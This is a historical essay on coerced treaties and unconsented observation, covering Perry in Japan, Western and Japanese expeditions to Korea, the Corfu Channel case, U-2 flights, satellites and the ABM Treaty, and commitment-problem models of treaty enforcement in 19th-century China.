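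### The Convention of Kanagawa

Perry returned on 13 February 1854, earlier than he had promised, and eventually had nine ships. *The Black Ships Shock*, an article on the website Nippon.com based partly on Japanese diaries and news sheets, puts their crews at more than 2,000 men. A priest near Yokohama wrote that villagers moved their household goods away from the sea in case the talks failed, but that by April they were sorry to see the sailors go.

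The shogunate had spent the winter deciding what to do. Its chief councillor, Abe Masahiro, had taken the unusual step of asking the feudal lords for their opinions. Most disliked the American proposals, but many also thought Japan was not ready to fight. According to HeinOnline's *The Perry Expedition to Japan*, the shogun also thought Japan lacked the modern weapons to resist.

Japan may have decided on its main concessions before Perry's ships moved up the bay again. Perry's journal records that on 19 February an interpreter told Captain Adams in confidence that the commissioners had orders to receive the President's proposals favourably if Perry would meet them at Uraga. The interpreter may have been bargaining, but the formal reply of 8 March supports his account. It cited ancient laws and the shogun's recent death as obstacles, but said that Japan was "governed now by imperative necessity"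 and would grant coal, wood, water, provisions and help for ships in distress.

Perry still refused to go to Uraga. He wrote that he would rather have a reputation for "unreasonable obstinacy" than for yielding, because one retreat would teach the Japanese that persistence worked. He was also stubborn about small matters. He made the Japanese take down a cloth screen around the treaty house before he would land with his escort of 500 men. When a marine died, the commissioners wanted the body sent to Nagasaki. Perry proposed burying it on an island in the bay where he privately hoped to acquire an interest, and they gave him a plot at Yokohama instead.

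Perry asked for a treaty with terms like those China had given the United States. He warned that if he failed, his government would probably send more ships, perhaps with stricter orders. The Japanese offered to open Nagasaki immediately and another port in five years. Perry refused Nagasaki, where the Dutch had lived under close restrictions. The two sides signed the treaty on 31 March.

| Subject | American request | Japanese offer, March 1854 | Convention of Kanagawa |
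|---|---|---|---|
| Castaways | Kind treatment and protection of property | Transport to Nagasaki, with limits on movement | Transport to Shimoda or Hakodate, with no confinement |
| Ports for supplies | One in Fillmore's letter; as many as in China in Perry's | Nagasaki, and another after five years | Shimoda at once and Hakodate after a year |
| Trade | Free trade, if necessary as an experiment | None | Purchases through Japanese officials only |
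| Consul | Part of the terms Perry sought | None | One at Shimoda, no sooner than eighteen months after signing |

The treaty left out general trade, one of Fillmore's main requests, although HeinOnline states that it acceded to all of the American demands. It also gave Americans no right to settle and no exemption from Japanese courts. Its terms on supplies and castaways extended the policy under which Japan had filled Biddle's water casks.

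Two clauses of the 1854 treaty allowed the United States to gain more later. One gave it any privilege that Japan later granted to another country. The other provided for an American consul, but its English and Japanese versions differed. The English version allowed a consul if either government considered one necessary, while Japanese officials understood that both had to agree. When Townsend Harris arrived in 1856 to take up the post, they tried to send him away. He stayed and negotiated the commercial treaty of 1858.

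### Korea resists, 1866 and 1871

The Daewongun, father of the young King Gojong, ruled Korea in the 1860s as de facto regent. In early 1866 his government executed nine French missionaries and began killing Korean Catholics by the thousand. One of the surviving priests reached China and told Rear Admiral Pierre-Gustave Roze, who commanded the French squadron there, about the killings.

Roze began in September by sending two small ships up the Han River to chart the channel as far as the outskirts of Seoul. Perry had delivered his demand and surveyed the bay in the same week, but Roze went back to China for the rest of his force, and the Koreans called up troops while he was away.

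Roze returned in October with seven ships and about 600 men, and took the town of Ganghwa, on the island that guards the mouth of the river. He demanded that Korea punish the ministers responsible for the executions and send an envoy with full powers to make a treaty. The Daewongun did neither. On 9 November Korean troops in a fortified temple drove back about 160 French attackers and wounded about thirty of them. Roze left within days without a treaty, taking silver and about 300 volumes from a royal library. The Daewongun could tell his people that they had beaten a European power.

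That August a Korean crowd and garrison had also burned an armed American merchant ship, the *General Sherman*, near Pyongyang and killed everyone aboard. The United States wanted an explanation and a treaty that would protect shipwrecked sailors and, if possible, open trade. In May 1871 its minister to China, Frederick Low, arrived off Ganghwa with Rear Admiral John Rodgers and five warships, the *Colorado*, *Alaska*, *Benicia*, *Monocacy* and *Palos*, carrying about 1,200 men.

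Low followed Perry's example closely. When minor officials came out to the ships, he declined to see them because of their rank. His secretary told them that the Americans meant to survey the channel peacefully. They raised no objection, and Low took this as permission.

On 1 June four launches, with the *Monocacy* and *Palos*, entered the narrow strait between Ganghwa and the mainland. The forts opened fire and wounded two Americans, and the gunboats then silenced the forts. Korean officials explained in writing that the strait was a military gateway to the capital, closed to all foreign ships, and that the French had attacked there less than five years before. They also sent cattle, chickens and eggs for the crews, which the Americans declined.

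Rodgers gave Korea ten days to apologise. Korea did not, and on 10 June he landed about 650 sailors and marines. They took the forts one by one and stormed the last, a hilltop citadel, the next day. Three Americans died there. The attackers counted 243 Korean bodies around the citadel and estimated the total Korean death toll at about 350, though the figure in Korean records is much lower.

The operation was a clear military success but had no political effect. Local officials refused to forward Low's letters to the king. To do more, Rodgers would have had to march on Seoul, but he had neither the men nor the orders, and the squadron left on 3 July. The Daewongun put up stone tablets across the country, inscribed with a warning that failing to fight the Western barbarians meant appeasing them, and that appeasing them meant selling the country.

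### The *Un'yo* and the Treaty of Ganghwa

In 1868 Japan's new government, which had overthrown the shogunate, wrote to Korea to announce the emperor's return to power. Korean officials at Busan refused the letter because it used characters for "emperor" that they reserved for the ruler of China, and Korea went on refusing contact for years. But in late 1873 King Gojong pushed his father aside and began to rule for himself, and his ministers were more willing to talk.

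In 1875 the Japanese gunboat *Un'yo* was surveying the Korean coast. On 20 September its commander, Inoue Yoshika, took a boat towards the strait where Korea had fired on the American launches. He knew the Americans had been attacked while surveying there, whether or not he meant to provoke an attack himself. The forts fired on him. The *Un'yo* bombarded one of them, and its crew then landed on the nearby island of Yeongjong, where they killed 35 Koreans and suffered two casualties. Japan told other governments that the boat had been looking for drinking water.

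Japan then returned with an envoy and more force, which neither France nor the United States had done after a clash at Ganghwa. Kuroda Kiyotaka arrived early in 1876 with warships and several hundred soldiers, while the army prepared reinforcements at home. He demanded satisfaction for the firing on the *Un'yo* and presented a draft treaty. Japan had also sent a diplomat to Beijing, where Chinese officials said that Korea, though a tributary, managed its own affairs. They told the Korean government about the mission and did not encourage it to fight.

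Korea signed on 26 February 1876. The Treaty of Ganghwa went much further than the Convention of Kanagawa:

- Article 1 declared Korea an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan.
- Articles 4 and 5 kept Busan open and promised two more ports, which became Wonsan and Incheon.
- Article 7 described the unsurveyed Korean coast as dangerous to shipping and allowed Japanese mariners to survey and chart it freely.
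- Article 10 put Japanese who committed crimes in the open ports under Japanese courts.

Article 7 of the 1876 Treaty of Ganghwa gave Japan a legal right to survey Korea's coast, the act that had started the fighting. Korea gained no matching right on the coast of Japan. The safety argument for the surveys was valid, since uncharted rocks endangered all ships, but the charts would help gunboats as well as merchant ships.

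The Koreans won a concession on wording when they objected to a draft that ranked Japan's emperor above their king. The treaty referred instead to the two countries' governments. Its preamble presented it as a renewal of old friendship, which was easier to defend in Seoul than a first treaty with a Western power would have been.

### The American treaty of 1882

The United States tried again in 1880. Commodore Robert Shufeldt called at Busan in the *Ticonderoga*, but the local prefect would not take his letter. Shufeldt asked Japan to forward it, but that also failed.

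Access to Korea eventually came through China. Li Hongzhang, the Chinese official in charge of dealings with Korea, had come to fear Japanese and Russian designs on the peninsula, and he thought Korean treaties with several Western powers would restrain both countries. A Chinese diplomat in Tokyo had made the same case in a pamphlet that a Korean envoy took home in 1880. The pamphlet persuaded the king, though many scholars protested.

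Shufeldt and Li worked out most of the text at Tianjin in the spring of 1882. A Korean official was in the city but did not take part in the talks. Li wanted an article calling Korea a dependency of China. Shufeldt refused, and the king made the statement in a separate letter to the President. Chinese officials accompanied the Americans to Korea for the signing near Incheon on 22 May.

Shufeldt arrived in a single warship, the *Swatara*, and fired only salutes. The terms were better for Korea than those of its 1876 treaty with Japan. Korea could charge duties of up to 10 percent on ordinary imports and 30 percent on luxuries, whereas Japanese goods entered duty-free. Americans would come under their own consuls' courts, but only until Korea had reformed its laws. Each government also promised its good offices if a third power treated the other "unjustly or oppressively".

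Coercion played a part in Korea's 1882 treaty with the United States. Korea signed because it feared Japan and Russia, and because China pressed it to. But the United States got the treaty through a mediator in a few months. It had failed to get one by force in 1871, even though it sent 650 men and captured the Korean forts.

### Why the results differed

| Mission | Main demand | What the coercer did afterwards | Result |
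|---|---|---|---|
| Biddle, 1846 | Talks on trade, if Japan wished | Left when told to | Refusal |
| Perry, 1853–54 | Delivery of a letter, then a treaty | Returned after seven months with more ships | Treaty without general trade |
| Roze, 1866 | Punishment of ministers, and a treaty | Left and did not return | No treaty |
| Low and Rodgers, 1871 | Treaty on castaways, and trade if possible | Left and did not return | No treaty |
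| Kuroda, 1876 | Trade, ports and legal privileges | Brought soldiers, with more in reserve | Treaty |
| Shufeldt, 1882 | Trade and protection for seamen | Worked through China | Treaty |

The size of the demand can't explain why Korea refused Low in 1871 but granted Japan far more five years later. Low's main request, about castaways, was modest, and Korea already sent castaways home through China. A small demand may have helped Perry, who asked for little and settled for less. Roze's failure also fits this explanation, because he wanted Korea to punish its own ministers, which no government easily does on a foreigner's orders.

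The target's domestic politics explain more. The Daewongun had staked his authority on keeping foreigners out, and after 1866 he could claim that resistance worked. Receiving Low's letter would have weakened him considerably. Gojong had no such record to protect and had some reason to distinguish himself from his father. In Japan, Abe had spread responsibility among the lords, and he could describe his concessions to Perry as relief for sailors.

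All three governments knew what Western navies had done to China. Japanese officials had followed the Opium War of 1839–42 through Dutch and Chinese reports, and softened their rules on foreign ships as the war ended. The Koreans knew that British and French troops had entered Beijing in 1860. The Daewongun concluded that he had to arm and keep the foreigners out, while Abe concluded that Japan had to buy time. News of China's defeats could support either policy, so its effect depended mainly on who interpreted it.

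The successful expeditions differed from the failed ones more in their ability to keep up pressure than in their firepower. Rodgers inflicted heavy losses but left Korea without a treaty, while Perry obtained one from Japan without fighting. Perry said he would return and did, and his deep-water frigates could wait within sight of Edo, which depended on shipping. Seoul lay up a shallow river that the largest foreign ships could not enter. France and the United States were also far away and had little at stake in Korea. Japan was close and had more at stake, and the Koreans could expect it to still be there the following year.

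China's advice also mattered. In 1866 and 1871, Beijing disclaimed responsibility for Korea's decisions and did not press Korea to yield. By 1876 it wanted to avoid a war over Korea, and by 1882 it was promoting a treaty.

We can't determine from two countries which of these differences was decisive. Between 1871 and 1876 Korea's ruler, China's attitude and the identity of the coercer all changed, and any one of these changes might have been enough. The six missions also weren't independent of each other. Perry had studied Biddle's failure, Low imitated Perry, the Koreans at Ganghwa remembered the French, and Japan's leaders had seen the method used on their own country in 1853. The cases are good evidence that the method can fail against a determined government even when the attacker wins the battle, but we can't estimate from them how often it works.

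### From Ganghwa to annexation

The Daewongun had warned that one concession would lead to others, and with Japan it did. In August 1876 Japan obtained supplementary terms that let its goods into Korea free of duty. When Korea began to tax its own merchants on the trade at Busan in 1878, Japan sent a warship and Korea gave up the tax. In July 1882, two months after the American treaty, mutinous soldiers in Seoul attacked the Japanese legation. Japan demanded an indemnity and the right to keep troops in the capital to guard its diplomats, and Korea agreed to both.

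Article 1 of the Treaty of Ganghwa had recognised Korea as independent, which helped Japan chiefly by denying China's claims. Japan fought China over Korea in 1894–95 and made China renounce those claims, then fought Russia in 1904–05. In November 1905, with Japanese troops around the palace, Korean ministers signed a treaty that handed the country's foreign relations to Japan. Gojong refused to approve it and appealed for American help under the good-offices clause of 1882. President Theodore Roosevelt, who had already accepted Japanese control, did nothing in response.

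Japan forced Gojong to abdicate in 1907 and disbanded the Korean army. On 22 August 1910 the Korean prime minister signed a treaty of annexation, and Korea ceased to exist as a state. Japan had recognised Korea's independence in the first article of the Treaty of Ganghwa, so the treaty failed the test of whether the coercer kept its own side of the agreement.

Korea's compliance in 1876 did not make annexation inevitable. Japan's leaders had no settled plan for it then, and it came only after thirty-four years and two major wars. A refusal might have brought an invasion sooner. Japan had also given way to a stronger navy and soon faced further demands, yet it kept its independence. The Americans who pressed Japan were an ocean away and wanted ports and trade, whereas Korea had yielded to a neighbour that later wanted to control the whole country.

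## Watching without consent: minesweeping, spy flights and satellites

A government can use observation to get information that the other side refuses to provide by agreement. The surveys in Edo Bay and off Ganghwa mostly supported demands for a treaty, but Britain in 1946 wanted the information itself, as evidence about a minefield, and so did the United States in the 1950s, to count Soviet bombers and missiles. The target may hide what it has or attack the observer, however, and the resulting dispute can disrupt negotiations on other subjects.

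### The Corfu Channel

The North Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from Albania and runs partly through Albanian waters. On 15 May 1946 an Albanian battery fired towards two British cruisers there. Britain claimed the right of innocent passage, under which ships may pass peacefully through an international strait without permission. Albania replied that foreign ships needed its authorisation. In September the Admiralty told its Mediterranean commander that the government was again considering diplomatic relations with Albania and wanted to know whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves".

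Two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed through the Corfu Channel on 22 October 1946, partly to test how Albania would respond. The Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944 and checked it in 1945, but the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead, while the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) gives 45. Another 42 men were injured.

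Britain announced that it would sweep the channel again. Albania refused to consent to any sweep inside its territorial waters, and an international mine-clearance board approved one only if Albania agreed. On 11 November Albania protested against Britain's "unilateral decision" but proposed a mixed commission to define the channel before any sweep. Britain did not wait, because it feared that the minelayers or the Albanians would remove the evidence. Its minesweepers went in on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers positioned to the west and a French naval officer observing. They cut 22 moored mines and sent two to Malta for experts to examine.

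The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* went against both governments. By eleven votes to five, the judges held Albania responsible for the explosions, although they could not establish who had laid the mines. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, the nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and Albania was watching those waters closely, so the judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Judge Zoričić disagreed, pointing out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that day.

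The Court found the October passage lawful, even though it accepted that Britain meant to show enough force to stop Albania from firing again. It held unanimously that the November sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain argued that it had entered to secure evidence for an international tribunal. The judges replied that only the most powerful states could use such a right, and that it could pervert international justice. They also rejected Britain's defence of self-help, but treated Albania's conduct after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance.

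Yet the judges relied on what the unlawful sweep had found. They matched the damage to the two destroyers with the type of mine recovered in November and concluded that the ships had hit the same minefield. Britain's only penalty was the declaration that it had broken the law. When the Court asked for the squadron's sailing orders, Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it.

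In December 1949 the Court awarded Britain £843,947, which Albania did not pay. Britain in turn blocked Albania's share of a pool of gold that the Allies had recovered from Germany. In Hansard (1990), a British minister was still telling Parliament that Albania would get no gold until it paid. The two governments settled in May 1992, after a new government had taken office in Albania and the two countries had restored relations. Albania would pay $2 million, and Britain would approve the release of about 1,574 kilograms of gold.

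An American embassy cable, the State Department's *British and Albanians Agree on Gold and Claims Settlement* (1992), describes how the two governments reached that figure. The British negotiator named it and refused to haggle, and his Albanian counterpart accepted immediately. Albania had informally suggested the same sum the year before. Agreeing on how to word the regret over the incident took much longer, and in the end both sides expressed regret. France and the United States also had to consent to the release of the gold, and the transfer and payment were not completed until October 1996, according to Hansard (1996).

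Britain therefore gathered its evidence in two days but did not receive compensation until 47 years after the judgment. It had withheld the gold for decades without result, so Albania's change of government explains the timing of the settlement better than the pressure does. But withholding the gold gave Britain something to trade when a government willing to settle took office.

### Open Skies

By 1949 the Soviet Union was hiding its bombers, missiles, submarines and nuclear plants. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of its spy planes, describes American aircraft flying through gaps in Soviet radar cover to take photographs. One went 450 miles inland to Igarka in Siberia. At first Moscow only protested, but in 1950 its fighters began attacking aircraft that came near the border.

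President Eisenhower proposed a lawful alternative, which became known as Open Skies, at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. He presented the plan as protection against surprise attack and a first step towards inspected disarmament.

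Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, rejected Eisenhower's proposal for mutual surveillance flights over drinks the day it was made. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen recorded a "100 percent negative" reaction in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said the flights would help both countries' intelligence services confirm their fragmentary information but would not change their armaments. Eisenhower answered that such knowledge would reassure both sides in peacetime.

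Moscow had its own plan, which would place ground inspectors at sites such as ports and airfields to detect army movements. Eisenhower thought it would need too many inspectors, but he told Khrushchev he would accept it if the Soviet Union accepted his. By Eisenhower's account in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out". According to a chronology from ICAAD, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, raised objections by letter in September and declined again in February 1956.

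Open Skies offered both countries the same rights, but the Soviet Union had hidden far more, so it would have given up more and gained less. Some Americans were uneasy too. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes on "peaceful" reconnaissance dropping nuclear bombs on the United States at the same moment.

### The U-2 flights

Eisenhower authorised the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, in late 1954, before the Soviet refusal. That timing doesn't quite fit the argument by Astronautics Now, a website on space history, that the refusal left him no choice but to start spy flights. Soviet acceptance might have made secret flights unnecessary, but the United States was already preparing for them. Eisenhower and his advisers feared that losing a military aircraft deep inside Soviet territory could start a war, so they gave the U-2 to the CIA and civilian pilots.

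The flights over the Soviet Union began in July 1956. Eisenhower wanted them to stop as soon as there was evidence that the Soviets had detected or tracked one. The CIA's managers pointed out that such evidence would take at least 36 hours, and sometimes weeks, to reach them. Goodpaster (1956) notes in *Memorandum for the Record* that they agreed to fly at the maximum rate until the first report arrived, and that Eisenhower had wondered how Americans would react "if they were to do this to us".

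Soviet radar operators quickly learned to track the U-2. According to a declassified American report hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, the Soviet Union was grounding civil aircraft during U-2 overflights by 5 July. Two days later, it moved MiG-19 fighters into East Germany and Poland. On 10 July, its radars followed a U-2 for 3,000 miles with only two short periods of confusion, but its fighters could not reach the plane's altitude.

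Moscow protested the same day. Its note gave the routes of the first two flights but left out their passes over Moscow and Leningrad, which Soviet radar had missed. It also described the aircraft as an air force bomber. The White House stopped the flights that evening, according to an extract from the CIA history on The Area 51 Blog (2016). The Cold War Museum quotes the official American reply that no "military" aircraft had flown over the Soviet Union, which was true only because the CIA's aircraft counted as civilian.

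The protest stopped the U-2 flights for a time, which Soviet fighters had been unable to do. The flights later resumed, but Eisenhower approved just 24 in almost four years. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach's history, the U-2 was the most important source of intelligence on the Soviet Union from its first flight there. Its photographs helped end American fears of a "bomber gap", but they covered only the places it flew over, and in 1960 Americans were still arguing about a "missile gap".

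On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and the Soviet Union put its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on public trial. Eisenhower forbade any more flights over Soviet territory. Two weeks after the shootdown, a summit in Paris collapsed over the incident, and Eisenhower and Khrushchev lost a chance to talk. The flight may not have destroyed an agreement that was within reach. According to *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*, in late April the most Eisenhower had hoped for from the summit was "ease of tension".

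### Why satellites became acceptable

American Corona satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. The Soviet Union had itself set a precedent in 1957, when Sputnik crossed the United States without permission. In 1962 it proposed at the United Nations to outlaw spying from space. It began flying its own photographic satellites that same year, and dropped the proposal in 1963. Both countries came to tolerate routine photography from orbit without a treaty permitting it.

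A target deciding whether to resist observation faces a choice that resembles the earlier one between complying and refusing. Resistance is worthwhile if:

share of observation blocked × harm from observation > cost of blocking + chance of retaliation × value of the target's own observation

Suppose that observation harms the target by 50. Blocking 80 percent of an aircraft's work would prevent 40 of that harm and use resources worth 10. The target has no flights of its own to lose, so it resists. Against satellites, it might prevent only 20 percent of the harm, or 10, using resources worth 20. If its own satellites are worth 40 to it and the chance of retaliation is 0.5, it also faces an expected loss of 20. It would lose 40 in total to prevent 10 of harm, so it leaves the satellites alone. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the Soviet Union could shoot at the U-2 and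 later tolerate satellites with better cameras.

Tolerance still left each side free to attack the other's satellites or put nets over its missile sites. A formal promise became worth having when both governments wanted to limit their weapons and needed a way to check the limits. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Its Article XII, in the text from "The World and Japan" Database (1972), has three parts:

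- Each party may use its national technical means to check compliance, in a manner consistent with recognised principles of international law.
- Neither party may interfere with the other's national technical means when they operate in that manner.
- Neither party may use deliberate concealment that impedes such checks.

Because of the reference to international law, the protection covered satellites but not spy planes in Soviet airspace. The ban on concealment was also limited. Under the parallel clause in the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, neither country had to change its current construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. If one side saw something suspicious, it could raise the matter in a Standing Consultative Commission.

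Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of accepting national technical means and banning interference with them. The arrangement suited satellites because missile launchers and large radars are hard to hide and take a long time to build. It also gave each side a reason for restraint, since a country that blinded the other's satellites would endanger its own and appear to be preparing an attack. Both countries tested anti-satellite weapons while the treaty was in force, so inability alone does not explain why neither attacked the other's reconnaissance satellites.

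### The American withdrawal in 2002

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush notified Russia and three other former Soviet republics that the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* dates the formal withdrawal to 13 June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and he did not accuse Russia of interfering with satellites.

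The treaty had lasted almost thirty years, including a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its end is hard to classify under the test of whether an agreement changes by consent or by breach. Russia opposed the United States' withdrawal, but both parties had agreed in 1972 that either could leave after giving notice, so the withdrawal was not a breach. It does show that observation could not keep a party within a limit it no longer wanted. Satellites could reassure Washington that Russia was complying, but Washington no longer considered that enough reason to keep the treaty.

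The withdrawal from the 1972 treaty is poor evidence that the bargain over observation had failed. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons contained its own ban on interfering with observation and stayed in force between the two countries until 2009. The withdrawal also provides little evidence about coerced agreements, since neither superpower had forced the other to sign in 1972.

### Reciprocity, resistance and what can be seen

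| Observation | Could the target do the same? | Could the target stop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British sweep, 1946 | No | No | Evidence for Britain, and a legal finding against it |
| Open Skies, proposed 1955 | Yes | Yes, by refusing | No agreement |
| U-2 flights, 1956–60 | Not over the United States | Not until 1960 | Intelligence, then a broken summit |
| Satellites, from 1960 | Yes, from 1962 | Only with difficulty | Tolerance, then Article XII |

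Albania could not stop the British sweep, but it never accepted Britain's right to carry it out. The Soviet Union could not stop the U-2 at first either, and it improved its defences in response. Being unable to stop the intrusion was not enough to make either country consent. Reciprocity alone did not produce Soviet consent in 1955, when the Soviet Union could still keep most of its secrets by refusing. Satellites combined the two conditions, because the Soviet Union could not easily stop them and had its own to protect.

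Before satellites, the Soviet Union only partly matched American spy flights. The Eisenhower Foundation describes a paper on complaints from Iran, Pakistan and Turkey about Soviet flights over their territory, but preliminary American and Canadian reports showed no comparable pattern over North America. Moscow could therefore retaliate against America's allies, but it had no flights over the United States that it could offer to stop in exchange for an end to the U-2 flights.

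Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed. By 1972 the Soviet Union also had a much larger missile force than in 1955, so it had less weakness to hide, and both governments wanted to limit an expensive competition. Without that shared interest, they might have kept tolerating satellites but never written the practice into a treaty.

The information also has to be visible from where the observer is. The British needed the mines themselves, and even those did not show who had laid them. Eisenhower conceded in Geneva that no known inspection method could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons. The 1972 agreements avoided much of this difficulty by limiting launchers and radars, which satellites could count, rather than stored warheads. Similarly, a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot see what AI model its computers are training. When the important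 facts are inside a building, the observer usually needs the owner's cooperation, or at least someone inside.

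## What keeps a coerced treaty in force

After a fleet forces a government to sign a treaty, it usually leaves, and the government then has to decide, year after year, whether to comply. China evaded part of its first treaty with Britain from the 1840s until the two countries fought again in 1856. Japan's commercial treaty of 1858 provoked assassinations and attacks on foreign ships, yet later Japanese governments kept it until the other parties agreed to replace it.

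### The commitment problem

The commitment problem is acute between states because no higher authority can hold them to their promises. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to this difficulty. He builds on three that James Fearon distinguished in 1995, in which a state may attack because it expects to be weaker later, because striking first brings an advantage, or because a concession now would weaken it in the next dispute. Powell shows that all three can arise from a large, rapid shift in power.

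Suppose two states are dividing something, and a war would destroy a fraction d of its value. One state is weak now, but its chance of winning a war will soon rise by an amount s. To avoid a war today it must promise the stronger state a good share in future, and once it has grown strong it will no longer want to pay. If both states care enough about the future, the state that is strong now does better by fighting at once whenever

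s × (1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of the value, the threshold is a shift of 0.25 in the weak state's chance of winning. A settlement can survive a rise from 0.3 to 0.5, but not a rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

A naval expedition creates a similar shift in power, because the coercer is strongest while its ships are in the river. It therefore has a reason to take something it can hold, such as an island, instead of relying on the target's signature. The target worries about the coercer's promises too. Fearon found that a state facing repeated demands for territory will concede step by step without fighting if each concession shifts power only slightly. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power a great deal. The fortified isthmus that Stalin demanded from Finland in 1939 was probably such a concession.

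A treaty that both sides expect to last can also be harder to negotiate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates the bargaining over terms from the later problem of enforcing them. In his model two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and both lose by the delay. If they do not settle immediately, the average delay is

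gap between the deals ÷ [discount rate × (1 + both states' yearly costs of having no deal − gap)]

Suppose each state would get 0.7 a year from its preferred deal and 0.3 from the other, and loses 0.2 a year while there is no deal. States that discount the future at 10 percent a year will take four years on average to agree, and those that discount it at 2 percent will take twenty. A patient state has more to lose from a breach, which makes a treaty easier to enforce, but it will also wait longer for better terms. Tingley studies a similar negative effect of repeated dealings, although he notes that most experiments stress a positive one.

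Fearon also found that lopsided terms are hard to enforce between equals, because the state with the worse share is more tempted to cheat. A weak state will put up with worse terms if having no agreement would hurt it more. A coerced treaty is therefore most at risk when the target recovers its strength. If neither side expects a treaty to be enforceable, neither has a reason to bargain seriously, and a government may sign any terms without intending to keep them.

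### The yearly choice

The target's decision after signature resembles its earlier choice between complying and refusing, but it now has to make that choice repeatedly. It keeps the treaty while

yearly burden ≤ qD + b

As before, q is the chance of punishment, D is the damage it would do, and b is the yearly benefit the target would lose by breaking the treaty. In this illustrative example, the burden is 10, q is 0.6, D is 20 and b is 2. The target would expect to lose 12 + 2 = 14 by breaking the treaty, which is more than the burden, so it keeps the treaty. When the fleet leaves, q falls to 0.2 and the expected loss falls to 6, so the target breaks the treaty. If trade under the treaty then raises b to 7, the expected loss rises to 11, and the target keeps the treaty again although the fleet has not returned.

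Standing enforcement keeps q high. Domestic groups that profit from the treaty raise b if the government depends on them. Clauses that extend a concession to other powers may give more states a reason to punish a breach, though they also add to the burden. Peaceful revision lowers the burden. With the fleet gone and b still at 2, cutting the burden from 10 to 5 would keep the treaty in force, just as the extra trade would.

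The rule simplifies real behaviour because it allows a government only to observe a treaty or breach it. In practice, a government can pay an indemnity on time while obstructing a less welcome clause for years.

### Enforcement in China, 1842–1860

China's envoys signed the Treaty of Nanking aboard a British warship on 29 August 1842, at the end of the first Opium War. China agreed to open five ports to British trade, give up Hong Kong and pay Britain 21 million silver dollars. British troops were to stay on the islands of Zhoushan and Gulangyu until China had paid and opened the ports. China paid, and the last troops left Zhoushan in 1846.

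Entry to the walled city of Canton, however, was disputed. The treaty's English text let British subjects live in the cities, while the Chinese text kept merchants at the harbours and allowed only consuls inside the walls. Townspeople and local militias in Canton were violently opposed to letting foreigners in, and Chinese officials feared that admitting them would cause a riot. John Davis, the governor of Hong Kong, delayed Britain's withdrawal from Zhoushan to get the gates opened, but had to settle for a statement that China had postponed entry without refusing it.

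In 1847 Davis sailed up the river, disabled the forts' guns and obtained a promise that the British could enter Canton in two years. When the date came, the Chinese officials there refused. The militias had mobilised, and Davis's successor did not try to compel entry. The emperor rewarded the officials with titles. By then Britain held nothing as security for the promise, and the officials had more to fear from their own people than from a British squadron that might not come.

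In October 1856 Chinese officers arrested the crew of the *Arrow*, a Chinese-owned ship with a Hong Kong registration. British officials used the incident to demand entry to Canton again, and the navy bombarded the city. Britain and France captured it at the end of 1857 and occupied it until 1861. They also took the Taku forts, which guarded the river route to Tianjin and Beijing, and in June 1858 China signed the Treaty of Tianjin. The treaty promised Britain a resident minister in Beijing, more open ports, travel in the interior and an indemnity.

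Guiliang, one of the Chinese negotiators, advised the emperor that the treaties were only a way to get the warships to leave. He said the emperor could later disown them by punishing the negotiators for mismanagement. This is close to Fearon's case of a government that concedes freely because it doesn't expect to carry out the agreement.

British and French envoys returned in June 1859 to exchange ratifications in Beijing and found barriers across the river at Taku. Chinese officials told them to land at Beitang, just to the north, but the envoys tried to force their way through. Fire from the rebuilt forts sank several gunboats and killed or wounded more than 400 British sailors and marines. The American envoy took the Beitang route and exchanged ratifications that August without a fight. China was therefore resisting the manner of the envoys' arrival as well as the treaty, and Britain might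 have avoided the battle by accepting the detour.

In 1860 about 18,000 British, Indian and French troops landed, captured the forts and marched on Beijing. The Chinese seized a party of negotiators and their escort, and about twenty of the captives died. Lord Elgin, the British envoy, had the Summer Palace burned in reprisal. The emperor had fled, so his brother, Prince Gong, signed the Convention of Beijing in October. It confirmed the treaty of 1858, doubled the British indemnity, opened Tianjin to trade and gave Britain part of Kowloon.

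Holding territory had worked well as security for a payment, but it worked badly for a right that local officials had to keep granting after the troops left. Occasional raids did not solve this problem.

### Groups that gained from the treaties

For forty years after 1860, the Chinese court largely kept its treaties with Britain. It had more reason to fear punishment, since a foreign army had reached the capital, but it also had more to lose from a breach. Britain and France now helped the dynasty against the Taiping rebels, who held much of the lower Yangtze. The Chinese government's customs service, run by foreign managers, collected the duties on foreign trade and gave Beijing a dependable income. After the emperor died in 1861, Prince Gong and the Empress Dowager Cixi removed the advisers who had favoured resistance.

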